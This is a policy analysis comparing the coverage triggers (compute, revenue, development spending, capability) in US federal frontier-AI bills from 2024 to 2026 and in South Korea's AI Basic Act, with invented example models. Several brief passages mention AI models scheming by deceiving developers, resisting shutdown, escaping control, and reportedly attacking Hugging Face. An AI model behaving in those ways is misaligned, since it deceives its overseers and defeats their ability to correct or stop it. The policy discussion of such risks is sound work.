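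The bill also weakened Congress's veto over regulations. Normally an agency cannot reissue a rule in substantially the same form after Congress has rejected it. Under the model bill, changing one important threshold by 20% would make it a different rule. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could then propose 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, called the bill the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read. Thezvi defended much of it against Chilson but agreed that the 20% clause should go.

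Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the main civil liberties objection. He called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would restrict speech before it was published. The argument is strongest against permits for publishing model weights and much weaker against permits for hardware. It also applies to the other proposals that would have let officials block a release, so it isn't specific to CAIP's tiers.

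No member of Congress had agreed to sponsor the draft when it came out, according to a Politico Pro article quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). CAIP later published a successor that relied on independent audits before deployment.

### The Romney framework and its graded licences

A week after CAIP's release, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that would have covered far fewer models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, presents it as the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks from future models, in four areas: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear. The senators took the figure of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110. The framework was only a proposal, although AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) lists it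 as enacted.

A developer would notify an oversight body before training a covered model and obtain a licence before releasing it. The senators left open whether this body should be a new agency, an interagency committee, or the Commerce or Energy Department. Licences would be tiered by how well the model's safeguards dealt with the four risks. A low-risk model could be licensed for open release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use.

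If a general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations gave useful help with making a pathogen, the overseer might license it only for approved laboratories. If the developer added filters that reliably blocked such help, the model might qualify for wider use through the developer's own service. It would still be a poor candidate for open release, because anyone who downloaded it could remove the filters by fine-tuning.

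In this design, test results can make the restrictions lighter or heavier only after a model has passed 10^26 operations. They can't make the restrictions apply to a smaller model such as Dunlin, although they can in CAIP's second tier.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, welcomed the framework but thought it covered too few dangers. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argues that highly autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people use them, because developers may be unable to control them.

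### The bill that followed in December 2024

The four senators and Maggie Hassan turned the framework into the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. Its definition of a covered model, reproduced in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), was a joint trigger:

more than 10^26 operations AND (general-purpose OR designed for outputs on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities) AND accessible to users in the United States

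The second condition would have exempted Kestrel, which is large but neither general-purpose nor designed for a listed field. The biology part of the condition would have had almost no effect, because the bill dropped the executive order's lower compute threshold for biological models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, which had passed that lower threshold, would have needed about 170 times more compute for the bill to cover it.

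The third condition was awkwardly drafted, because the bill's main duties applied before a model's release, when the model is usually not yet accessible to users. A court would probably have read the condition as covering models that the developer intended to make accessible. That reading would still have left out models a company kept for internal research, unless the company's own staff counted as users.

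The bill replaced the graded licences with a decision on whether to allow deployment. A developer would evaluate its model using a method designed by a new Commerce Department office and submit the results. The office could open a review lasting up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if the safeguards were insufficient. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Violating other provisions could bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

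Senator Hassan's office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* justifies the bill by citing the danger that foreign adversaries, terrorists and less skilled criminals could misuse frontier AI. The sponsors did not adopt MIRI's suggestion. The bill would have barred the office it proposed from requiring evaluations of any risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber ones, so that office could not have required a test of whether a model resists being shut down.

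At least every two years, the Commerce Secretary would send Congress any recommended changes to the definition, based on what models could do in those fields. Only Congress could adopt them, so an official who found a dangerous model below 10^26 operations could do no more than recommend a new law.

### Compute alone in the 2025 bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It has the simplest trigger of the six, covering any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the bill, Kestrel's developer would have the same duties as the developer of a leading language model.

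The bill would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, to hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum in the 2024 bill. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The definition of a developer is also broad, including anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. A bank that substantially fine-tuned an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would therefore probably count as a developer, even if it used little compute itself. It would probably have no duties under SB 53.

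The bill uses capability to decide what the programme tests for, but not who has to take part. The department would look for loss of control, scheming (defined as deceiving developers or operators) and potential use as a weapon, among other things. The bill also defines artificial superintelligence by three abilities, including matching or exceeding people across most tasks, but a system with all three would trigger no duties if it had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

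The sponsors say the bill is meant to give Congress test data on which to base permanent rules. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend an oversight system, which could include licences, and propose ways to adapt it as training methods become more efficient. The Secretary could also propose a new definition of a covered system at any time, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it were enacted, so it would face much the same obstacles as a new bill.

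Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) says the bill gives the department no direct power to regulate developers, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the compulsory disclosure and the penalties. That description is fair, since the ban on deployment means developers must participate to do business. The review also notes that the bill provides no new money for the work. The 2024 bill, by contrast, authorised 50 million dollars for its office.

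### Why the bills stalled

Congress recorded no reasons for leaving these bills in committee. The transparency bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiList's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* shows no action after that. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act had almost no chance of passing, because its sponsors introduced it on 19 December 2024 and that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had more time, but Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025.

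Political support for strict federal rules had also weakened. OpenAI was among those advocating licences in 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government later worried about overregulation and actively opposed state laws on frontier AI. The paper still finds signs of agreement on a lighter duty to write and publish a safety framework, which none of the six federal proposals had made its main requirement. The proposals' compute figure outlasted their licences and permits, and the FRONTIER Act of 2026 combines the same 10^26 operations with thresholds for development spending.

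## US federal proposals in 2026: compute plus development spending

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published two versions of a proposed federal law on frontier AI in the summer of 2026. Both used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The June version used annual revenue to decide which companies had the heavier duties, as California and New York do. The July version combined AI development spending with a much lower revenue figure. Both would displace state laws, so a company that did not meet the federal criteria could be released from duties it already had under state law.

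### The June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, had two tiers:

frontier developer = more than 10^26 operations AND more than $50 million in revenue

large frontier developer = frontier developer AND more than $500 million in revenue

Revenue meant the gross revenue of the company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. The draft's frontier provisions borrowed heavily from the California, New York and Illinois measures, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The $500 million figure matched theirs, but the $50 million floor departed from them. A laboratory that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations but earned $20 million would not have been a frontier developer under the draft, whereas California gives it light duties.

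The draft would have required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed private organisation to continuously assess whether its precautions were adequate, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

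### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced the revised bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dropped the revenue floor for the lowest tier and added spending to the tiers above it:

frontier developer = more than 10^26 operations

large frontier developer = frontier developer AND more than $50 million in revenue AND at least $1 billion in AI development spending

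very large frontier developer = frontier developer AND more than $5 billion in revenue AND at least $10 billion in AI development spending

The dollar figures cover the previous 36 months, and a company recalculates them on the first day of every month. The middle tier's revenue figure therefore averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's. Companies in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

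| Tier | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; send Commerce summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; register and pay fees |
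| Very large frontier developer | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months; respond to its recommendations within 14 days |

An annual audit checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework. The verification organisation judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In June the bill applied this assessment to companies with $500 million in annual revenue. In July the sponsors moved it to the top tier, so a company that earned $4 billion and spent $12 billion over three years would need only the audit.

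The lowest tier has stronger penalties than California's. Any frontier developer can be penalized up to $1 million for each violation of most of the reporting rules, with each day counted separately, while California has no civil penalties for developers below its revenue threshold.

The capability criterion applies to emergency orders, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model, including its internal use, after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The orders could apply to models in all three tiers, but not to a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Secretary therefore could not use one to stop Shrike, the invented model that breaks into power companies' networks, because it took 5 ×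 10^25 operations to train.

Unless it provides otherwise, an order also applies to later models trained in substantial part on the outputs of the model it names. An order covers smaller models only in this situation. If the Secretary suspended a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations, its developer could not avoid the order by distilling a copy with 2 × 10^25. An unrelated company that distilled the same model probably could avoid it, because an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

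### What counts as development spending

The bill counts money "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. This is much broader than SB 1047's training cost, which covered only the price of compute for one model. Salaries, failed experiments and safety tests would all count if they relate to AI development. Spending counts regardless of its accounting treatment, so a company that buys chips counts the full price when it incurs the cost, even if its accounts spread it over five years.

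The list does not include the cost of running a finished model for customers. Many companies use the same chips to develop models and to run them, and the bill has no rule for dividing the cost. Suppose a developer's only large expense is $1.5 billion of chips. If it assigns 60% of them to development, its development spending is $900 million and it stays in the lowest tier. If it assigns 70%, the figure is $1.05 billion and it enters the middle tier, provided it has enough revenue. The developer chooses the split itself, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

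The definition also covers spending on any kind of AI, but this breadth does little harm because a company must meet the compute condition too. A bank that spent $1 billion on fraud detection would meet the spending condition, but it would have no duties unless it had also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Some of the bill's drafting needs correcting. The definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary", so read literally it would exclude a parent company that owns a laboratory directly, and the parent's revenue and spending would not count towards the laboratory's totals. The compute threshold also appears as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations if read as a multiplication. *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, gives the intended figure of 10^26.

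### Why the sponsors added spending

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" would spare smaller innovators from unnecessary red tape (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the June draft but did not mention the trigger specifically.

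Franklin's reason explains part of the change. A company that sells a popular product but does little AI development would avoid the heavier duties, which it could not do under a revenue test. But the sponsors also cut the revenue threshold so far that the heavier duties can now apply to companies with modest sales, including some younger firms. Small companies would then avoid those duties mainly because of the spending condition.

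The value of the remaining revenue condition is less clear. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI development is not a small innovator, even if its revenue is low. The condition mainly benefits laboratories that raise a lot of money and sell little, the same companies that supporters of New York's original spending test wanted to cover.

### A laboratory that spends heavily and earns little

Suppose a laboratory earned $5 million, $12 million and $20 million in its first three years, a total of $37 million. Over the same period it spent $200 million, $400 million and $1.2 billion on AI development, a total of $1.8 billion, including $417 million for a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations.

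Under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory meets the middle tier's spending condition but misses the revenue condition by $13 million. It must report incidents but doesn't need a safety framework or audit. If it uses the model only internally, it does not have to publish a report on the model or send Commerce summaries of its risks. The Secretary could still suspend the model in an emergency, but would have little information to help recognise one.

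In its fourth year the laboratory starts selling access to the model for $5 million a month. After three months, its revenue for the previous 36 months is about $50.8 million, assuming it earned its first-year revenue evenly over that year. It becomes a large frontier developer on the first day of the fourth month and then has 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, provided the law has been in force for at least a year. The monthly calculation brings it into the tier much sooner than California's test would, since sales of $60 million a year are far below California's $500 million threshold. But a laboratory that never sold anything would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $20 billion.

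### Thresholds that can only rise

An under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new post, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation came out.

The bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. The under secretary must choose the levels that best cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. If better algorithms made models like Shrike common at 5 × 10^25 operations, meeting this criterion would require a lower threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to set it. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill made strict definitions easier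 to adopt than to relax.

The June draft seems to have been more flexible. Trahan's office said it would let the Commerce Secretary update "key statutory definitions" and did not mention a limit to increases.

Raising the compute threshold would have the largest effect, because every tier depends on it. The largest training runs have probably reached about 10^27 operations, so companies have an argument for moving the threshold there. A developer whose largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations would then fall outside all three tiers, however much it spent, and the Secretary could no longer issue an emergency order against that model. Raising the spending thresholds would be a safer way to spare smaller companies, since it would leave incident reports and emergency orders in place.

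### Anthropic's lower compute threshold

In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination for a federal law:

covered developer = more than 10^25 FLOP AND (more than $500 million in annual AI revenue OR more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development)

Anthropic's proposed compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. A company needs to meet only one of the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory with no sales is covered if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Only revenue from AI counts, so companies that earn their money elsewhere are excluded unless they meet the spending threshold.

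David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover startups. That would be a good objection to a law that used compute alone, since 10^25 operations cost only about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. But Anthropic's proposal also has the company-size test, which excludes any startup that neither earns $500 million nor spends $1 billion in a year. The objection has more force as a worry about later changes, because Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria every year, and startups above 10^25 would be exempt only while the dollar figures stayed high.

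The next table applies the three proposals to four invented companies. The second company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It earned $700 million from AI last year and $1.2 billion over three years, but spent $600 million on AI development in that time. Shrike's developer spends $3 billion a year on AI and has trained no model larger than Shrike. The startup spent $28 million training Plover, the language model from the EU example, and has $30 million in annual revenue.

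| Company | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $20 million in revenue last year and $1.2 billion in spending | Not covered | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Profitable developer with low spending | Upper tier | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Large company that trained Shrike | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Startup that trained Plover | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

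Anthropic's framework covers the three companies that appear most able to build a dangerous model and can afford to comply. It would not cover Shrike if a small company had trained it. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem, that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later.

Under the framework, some duties depend on capability. A covered developer would have to publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, when it released a model materially more capable than its earlier ones in any of four dangerous areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could increase those risks. It would also have to publish a card for a release with materially weaker safeguards. A minor update would not require one, even if it took far more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

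As with SB 53, the rules would be less of a burden for Anthropic than for a competitor that publishes little. That is a reason to examine the duties in detail, but it does not make the trigger worse. A company trying to burden small rivals probably would not have added such high dollar thresholds.

### Coverage decided by officials

Under Trump's voluntary framework, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, officials decide, at a developer's request, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". This is closer to designation than to the presumptions and fixed thresholds in other laws. A developer can't tell whether its model is covered from its accounts and a compute estimate, as it can under the FRONTIER Act, but officials can consider a small model that a compute threshold would miss.

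Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit the kind of uncertainty that ARI complained about in August. Officials would have to give written reasons for a final order, and the company could challenge the order in court.

That protection covers only frontier models. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would fall below the compute threshold, so officials with some other legal power could still restrict it without following the bill's procedure. On this point, a company would be better off if its model exceeded the threshold.

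### Preemption of state triggers

The June draft would have preempted (overridden) for three years state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. Some of these laws had very different triggers from SB 53. Trahan's office listed among them California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and has no size threshold. It also listed the part of SB 942 that requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would have replaced this watermarking rule with voluntary standards.

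The July bill covers a narrower subject but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits and verification, or report incidents. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. Because the clause bars only "new" duties, those states could argue that duties already in force can continue, though the sponsors evidently intend otherwise.

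Preemption would reduce the duties of the profitable developer in the table. Its revenue of $700 million puts it in California's upper tier, where it must publish a safety framework. If the federal bill displaced that requirement, the developer would need no framework, because it would be in the lowest federal tier. So although the bill keeps the state laws' compute threshold, it would not simply apply those laws nationwide.

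The effect on smaller models is unclear. The preemption clause covers developers of any AI model, but the bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk from a frontier model. A state that required Shrike's developer to publish a safety plan could argue that the plan falls outside that definition, because Shrike was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The clause would probably preempt a state duty to report incidents, because that part covers safety incidents "involving an AI model" of any size. Shrike's developer could then have no duty to report an incident to either the state or the federal government.

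The bill sets no delay for preemption, but it would give large frontier developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. States could therefore lose the power to enforce their own requirements well before the federal ones began.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would displace state safeguards and provides no channel for whistleblowers. The consumer group Public Knowledge is more favourable. In an analysis that Trahan's office reprinted in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, it argues that the frontier needs "real rules, not voluntary guardrails".

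Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law met or exceeded the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and only for the specific functions Congress had taken over. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to meeting the second condition but falls short of the first, at least on coverage, because it leaves out every developer between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

Supporters of preemption argue that having many laws is costly. Londono (2026) writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute article on a separate framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, that a federal law must be unifying and preemptive because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". So far, however, the three state laws use the same or very similar frontier triggers. The FRONTIER Act would make companies calculate a new and more complicated spending figure, although it would also give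 them a single set of duties.

### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending there in September. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, had wanted the committee to consider amendments that month. Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Subramanyam was seeking new rules on containing models after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The bill would already require a frontier developer to report loss of control over a frontier model even if nobody was hurt. California's law and Anthropic's framework limit such reports to cases of death or bodily injury.

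Senators were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the bill as the most likely way for Congress to act that year, but reported disputes about how far it should go. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder.

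On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which takes the opposite position on state law. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could adopt stronger protections. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. Under such a law, the profitable developer in the table would keep its California duties whatever its federal tier.

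Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text, so its trigger could change before they introduce it. On 1 December, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterm elections and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

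## South Korea's AI Basic Act: separate tracks for compute and for use

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it promotes the country's AI industry, but it also places safety duties on two groups of AI systems. "High-performance AI" means systems that pass a compute threshold and meet two further conditions. "High-impact AI" means systems of any size that could seriously affect people in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Both sets of duties can apply to the same system, as Lee (2026) notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Under the Act, revenue and user numbers also determine which foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea.

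The Act left the compute figure and many other details to an enforcement decree, which took effect on the same day as the Act. The next table draws on CSET's translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), and the law firm Shin & Kim's summary of the final decree, *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

| Articles | Trigger | Main duties |
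|---|---|---|
| 32, high-performance AI | At least 10^26 FLOP AND cutting-edge technology AND likely widespread, significant effects on fundamental rights | Assess and reduce risks, manage incidents, report to the science ministry |
| 33 to 35, high-impact AI | Use in a listed field AND possible significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, supervise the system, keep records |
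| 36, domestic representative | No Korean address AND (1 trillion won in revenue OR 10 billion won in AI revenue OR over 1 million daily Korean users OR a fine for breaching a corrective order) | Appoint a representative in Korea |

Separate transparency rules require companies to tell users when a service relies on generative or high-impact AI, and to label generated content.

### Three conditions for high-performance AI

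Article 32 applies only to systems that meet all three conditions. The drafts were less clear. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025) described the September 2025 version as covering systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which suggests that officials could have added smaller ones. Shin & Kim's summary of the final decree joins the conditions with "and". A ZDNet Korea article by 김 (2026), *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, states explicitly that a system must meet all three, and adds people's lives and physical safety to the effects that count.

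The two added conditions can therefore only narrow the group of models that pass the compute threshold. Shrike, the invented model that breaks into power companies' networks, took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the threshold, so its developer would have no duties under Article 32, and no official could designate it. Kestrel, the satellite-image model, passes the threshold because it took 2 × 10^26 operations, but it probably fails the condition on serious effects.

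A model can stop being subject to the duties as the technology advances, even if the compute threshold stays the same, because it must be cutting-edge to be covered. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might have met that condition when the law took effect but fail it two years later. The EU also compares models with the most advanced ones, but a developer whose model exceeds the EU's compute threshold has to rebut a presumption. In South Korea, passing 10^26 does not appear to create any presumption about the other two conditions.

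Neither of those conditions has a numerical threshold, so applying them requires judgment. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, drafted a notice with more detailed criteria. But the official list of articles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) includes a confirmation procedure only for high-impact AI. A developer therefore has to decide first whether Article 32 covers its model. If the ministry disagrees, it can presumably order the developer to comply, and a court would make the final decision.

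A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the minister. According to Baker Botts, the draft notice set the first report due three months after confirmation. Further reports were due every year, a month after a material change or new risk, and seven days after a serious incident. Draft guidelines let developers measure compute by theoretical calculation, statistical estimate or hardware logs.

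Article 32 probably doesn't cover a company that never provides its model to others, because the Act defines an AI developer as someone who "develops and provides" AI. SB 53, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to assess the risks of using their models internally.

### How the ministry settled on 10^26

The ministry justified its compute threshold mainly by pointing to other governments. It presented the first draft decree on 8 September 2025 as "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. At a briefing nine days later, it said the threshold followed a US national security memorandum and was less strict than the EU's 10^25. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* also reported that no Korean or foreign model met the standard yet, but the government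 expected some to soon.

SB 53 became law in California later that month, giving the ministry a newer precedent. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an English translation of its 12 November announcement, cites California's threshold of 10^26 operations alongside the EU's 10^25. The ministry also said it could consider technological progress and risk even when a system exceeded the compute threshold. It described its general approach as "promoting rather than regulating".

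None of these explanations identifies a danger that begins at 10^26 operations. The Biden administration had not identified one either when it set that threshold in Executive Order 14110, so South Korea borrowed the number without a safety argument for it. The economic advantage is clearer, because a training run of 10^26 operations costs ten times as much as one of 10^25, and the higher threshold gives Korean developers much more room to grow before Article 32 can apply to them.

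The government revised the decree in July 2026. Shin & Kim's summary of the draft revision, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), lists main changes on public procurement, subsidies and research institutes, but none to the compute threshold.

### Deciding whether a use is high-impact

The Act lists ten fields for high-impact AI:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
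- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations
- decisions with a major effect on a person's rights or obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- student assessment, from early childhood to secondary education

The government can add fields by decree. A system used in one of these fields qualifies only if it could also significantly affect someone's life, safety or fundamental rights. The decree's criteria therefore cover how severe the possible harm is, how often it might occur and what is particular to the field. A hospital's system for ordering stationery would not qualify, although the hospital provides health care.

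A company must review its system against these criteria before offering it to customers. If the company is unsure, it can ask the ministry, which has 30 days to answer and can extend this once by another 30. Experts may advise the ministry, but their advice is not binding, and the company can challenge the result in court. This process gives businesses more help than Article 32 does.

For a high-impact system, the company must have plans for managing risks and for explaining the system's results, main criteria and training data. It must protect users, put named people in charge of supervising the system, and keep records for five years. It must also publish the main points of these measures, except for trade secrets. Under Article 35, companies should try to assess effects on fundamental rights, and public bodies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment.

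It is less clear how much human involvement takes a system out of the high-impact group. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January 2026 that "high-impact" referred to fully automated systems, but the Act's definition does not mention full automation. The government said no service in the country qualified yet, though self-driving vehicles at level 4 or above might in future.

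Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, told a seminar in November 2026 that leaving the final decision to a human does not settle whether an AI system is high-impact. If an employee consults an AI score before rejecting a job applicant, someone still has to determine how much the score influenced the decision. Kang called for clearer criteria, as 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Kang's approach is closer than the government's to the text of the Act, which refers to effects on people. The government's reading also makes it easy for companies to avoid the duties by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends.

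Kang also raised a problem with companies that build AI for their own use, such as a bank that screens borrowers with its own model. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so is neither an AI developer nor a business that provides AI services. If that argument succeeded, the bank might not have to tell applicants that AI assessed them, which would make it harder for them to contest a refusal. Kang said the Act should rule out the argument, but did not claim that such a bank is exempt.

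Business groups, by contrast, want the law to apply more narrowly. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries proposed 19 changes to the law and objected to applying the same rules to in-house AI as to services sold to customers (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). That objection is reasonable for a tool that summarises internal documents, but it is a poor reason to exempt the bank's model, which affects people outside the company.

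### Size tests for foreign companies

The rule on domestic representatives is an alternative trigger. It applies to an AI company without an address or place of business in Korea if the company meets any one of four conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about 681 million dollars) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about 6.8 million dollars) in the previous year
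- an average of more than 1 million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a fine for violating a corrective order

The revenue and user conditions cover different kinds of companies. A foreign retailer with 2 billion dollars in sales could need a representative for a small AI service in Korea, because the first condition counts all its revenue. The provider of a free chatbot with no revenue could need one because of how many users it has. The ministry took the revenue figures from existing Korean laws on online services and personal data.

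These conditions do not determine whether a model is high-performance or high-impact. The representative submits safety results under Article 32, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company comply. Because the Act covers foreign AI that affects Korean users or markets, the rule gives the ministry someone in Korea to contact.

The fourth condition was broader in the November draft, which covered any company that the ministry had asked for data after an incident involving its AI service. The final version applies only after a company has been fined, so it cannot apply to any new company while the ministry is not imposing fines. A small foreign company could have a serious incident in that period and still not need a representative.

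### A hospital model and a large general model

Suppose a Korean company uses 10^21 operations to train Curlew, an invented model that looks for tumours in chest scans, and sells it to hospitals. That amount of compute is one hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so Article 32 does not apply. But Curlew is used in two of the listed fields, health care and medical devices. A missed tumour can kill a patient, and hospitals may use Curlew on thousands of people, so the severity and frequency of possible harm both make the model more likely to count as high-impact.

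Whether Curlew counts as high-impact could depend on the doctor's role. If a radiologist examines every scan and makes the diagnosis, Curlew would not count under the government's January reading. If a hospital lets Curlew clear normal-looking scans without a doctor, it probably would. The company can ask the ministry, which should answer within 60 days.

Even then, Curlew's developer might have little new to do, because the decree treats the Act's duties as fulfilled if a company has taken the same or similar measures under another law. The ministry gives the Digital Medical Products Act as an example. A hospital that buys Curlew is probably a user, and the Act places no duties on users.

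The laboratory in the California example has 20 million dollars in revenue and a large general model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. If it is based in the United States and offers the model in Korea, it could have the full safety duties there, because Article 32 has no revenue condition. Its low revenue would still exempt it from California's heavier duties.

The model exceeds the compute threshold and, if it can help with serious cyberattacks, probably meets the condition on widespread effects. The laboratory's best argument is that the model is no longer cutting-edge, since the largest training runs are probably now several times bigger than the model's own. The ministry could reply that the cutting-edge condition concerns the technology, and an efficient model can be cutting-edge without being the largest.

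If a Korean recruitment firm then uses the model to reject job applicants automatically, its service is probably high-impact as well. The recruiter must manage the risks of the hiring service, while the laboratory remains responsible for the model's safety under Article 32. If the recruiter does not substantially change the system, it can rely on measures the laboratory has already taken.

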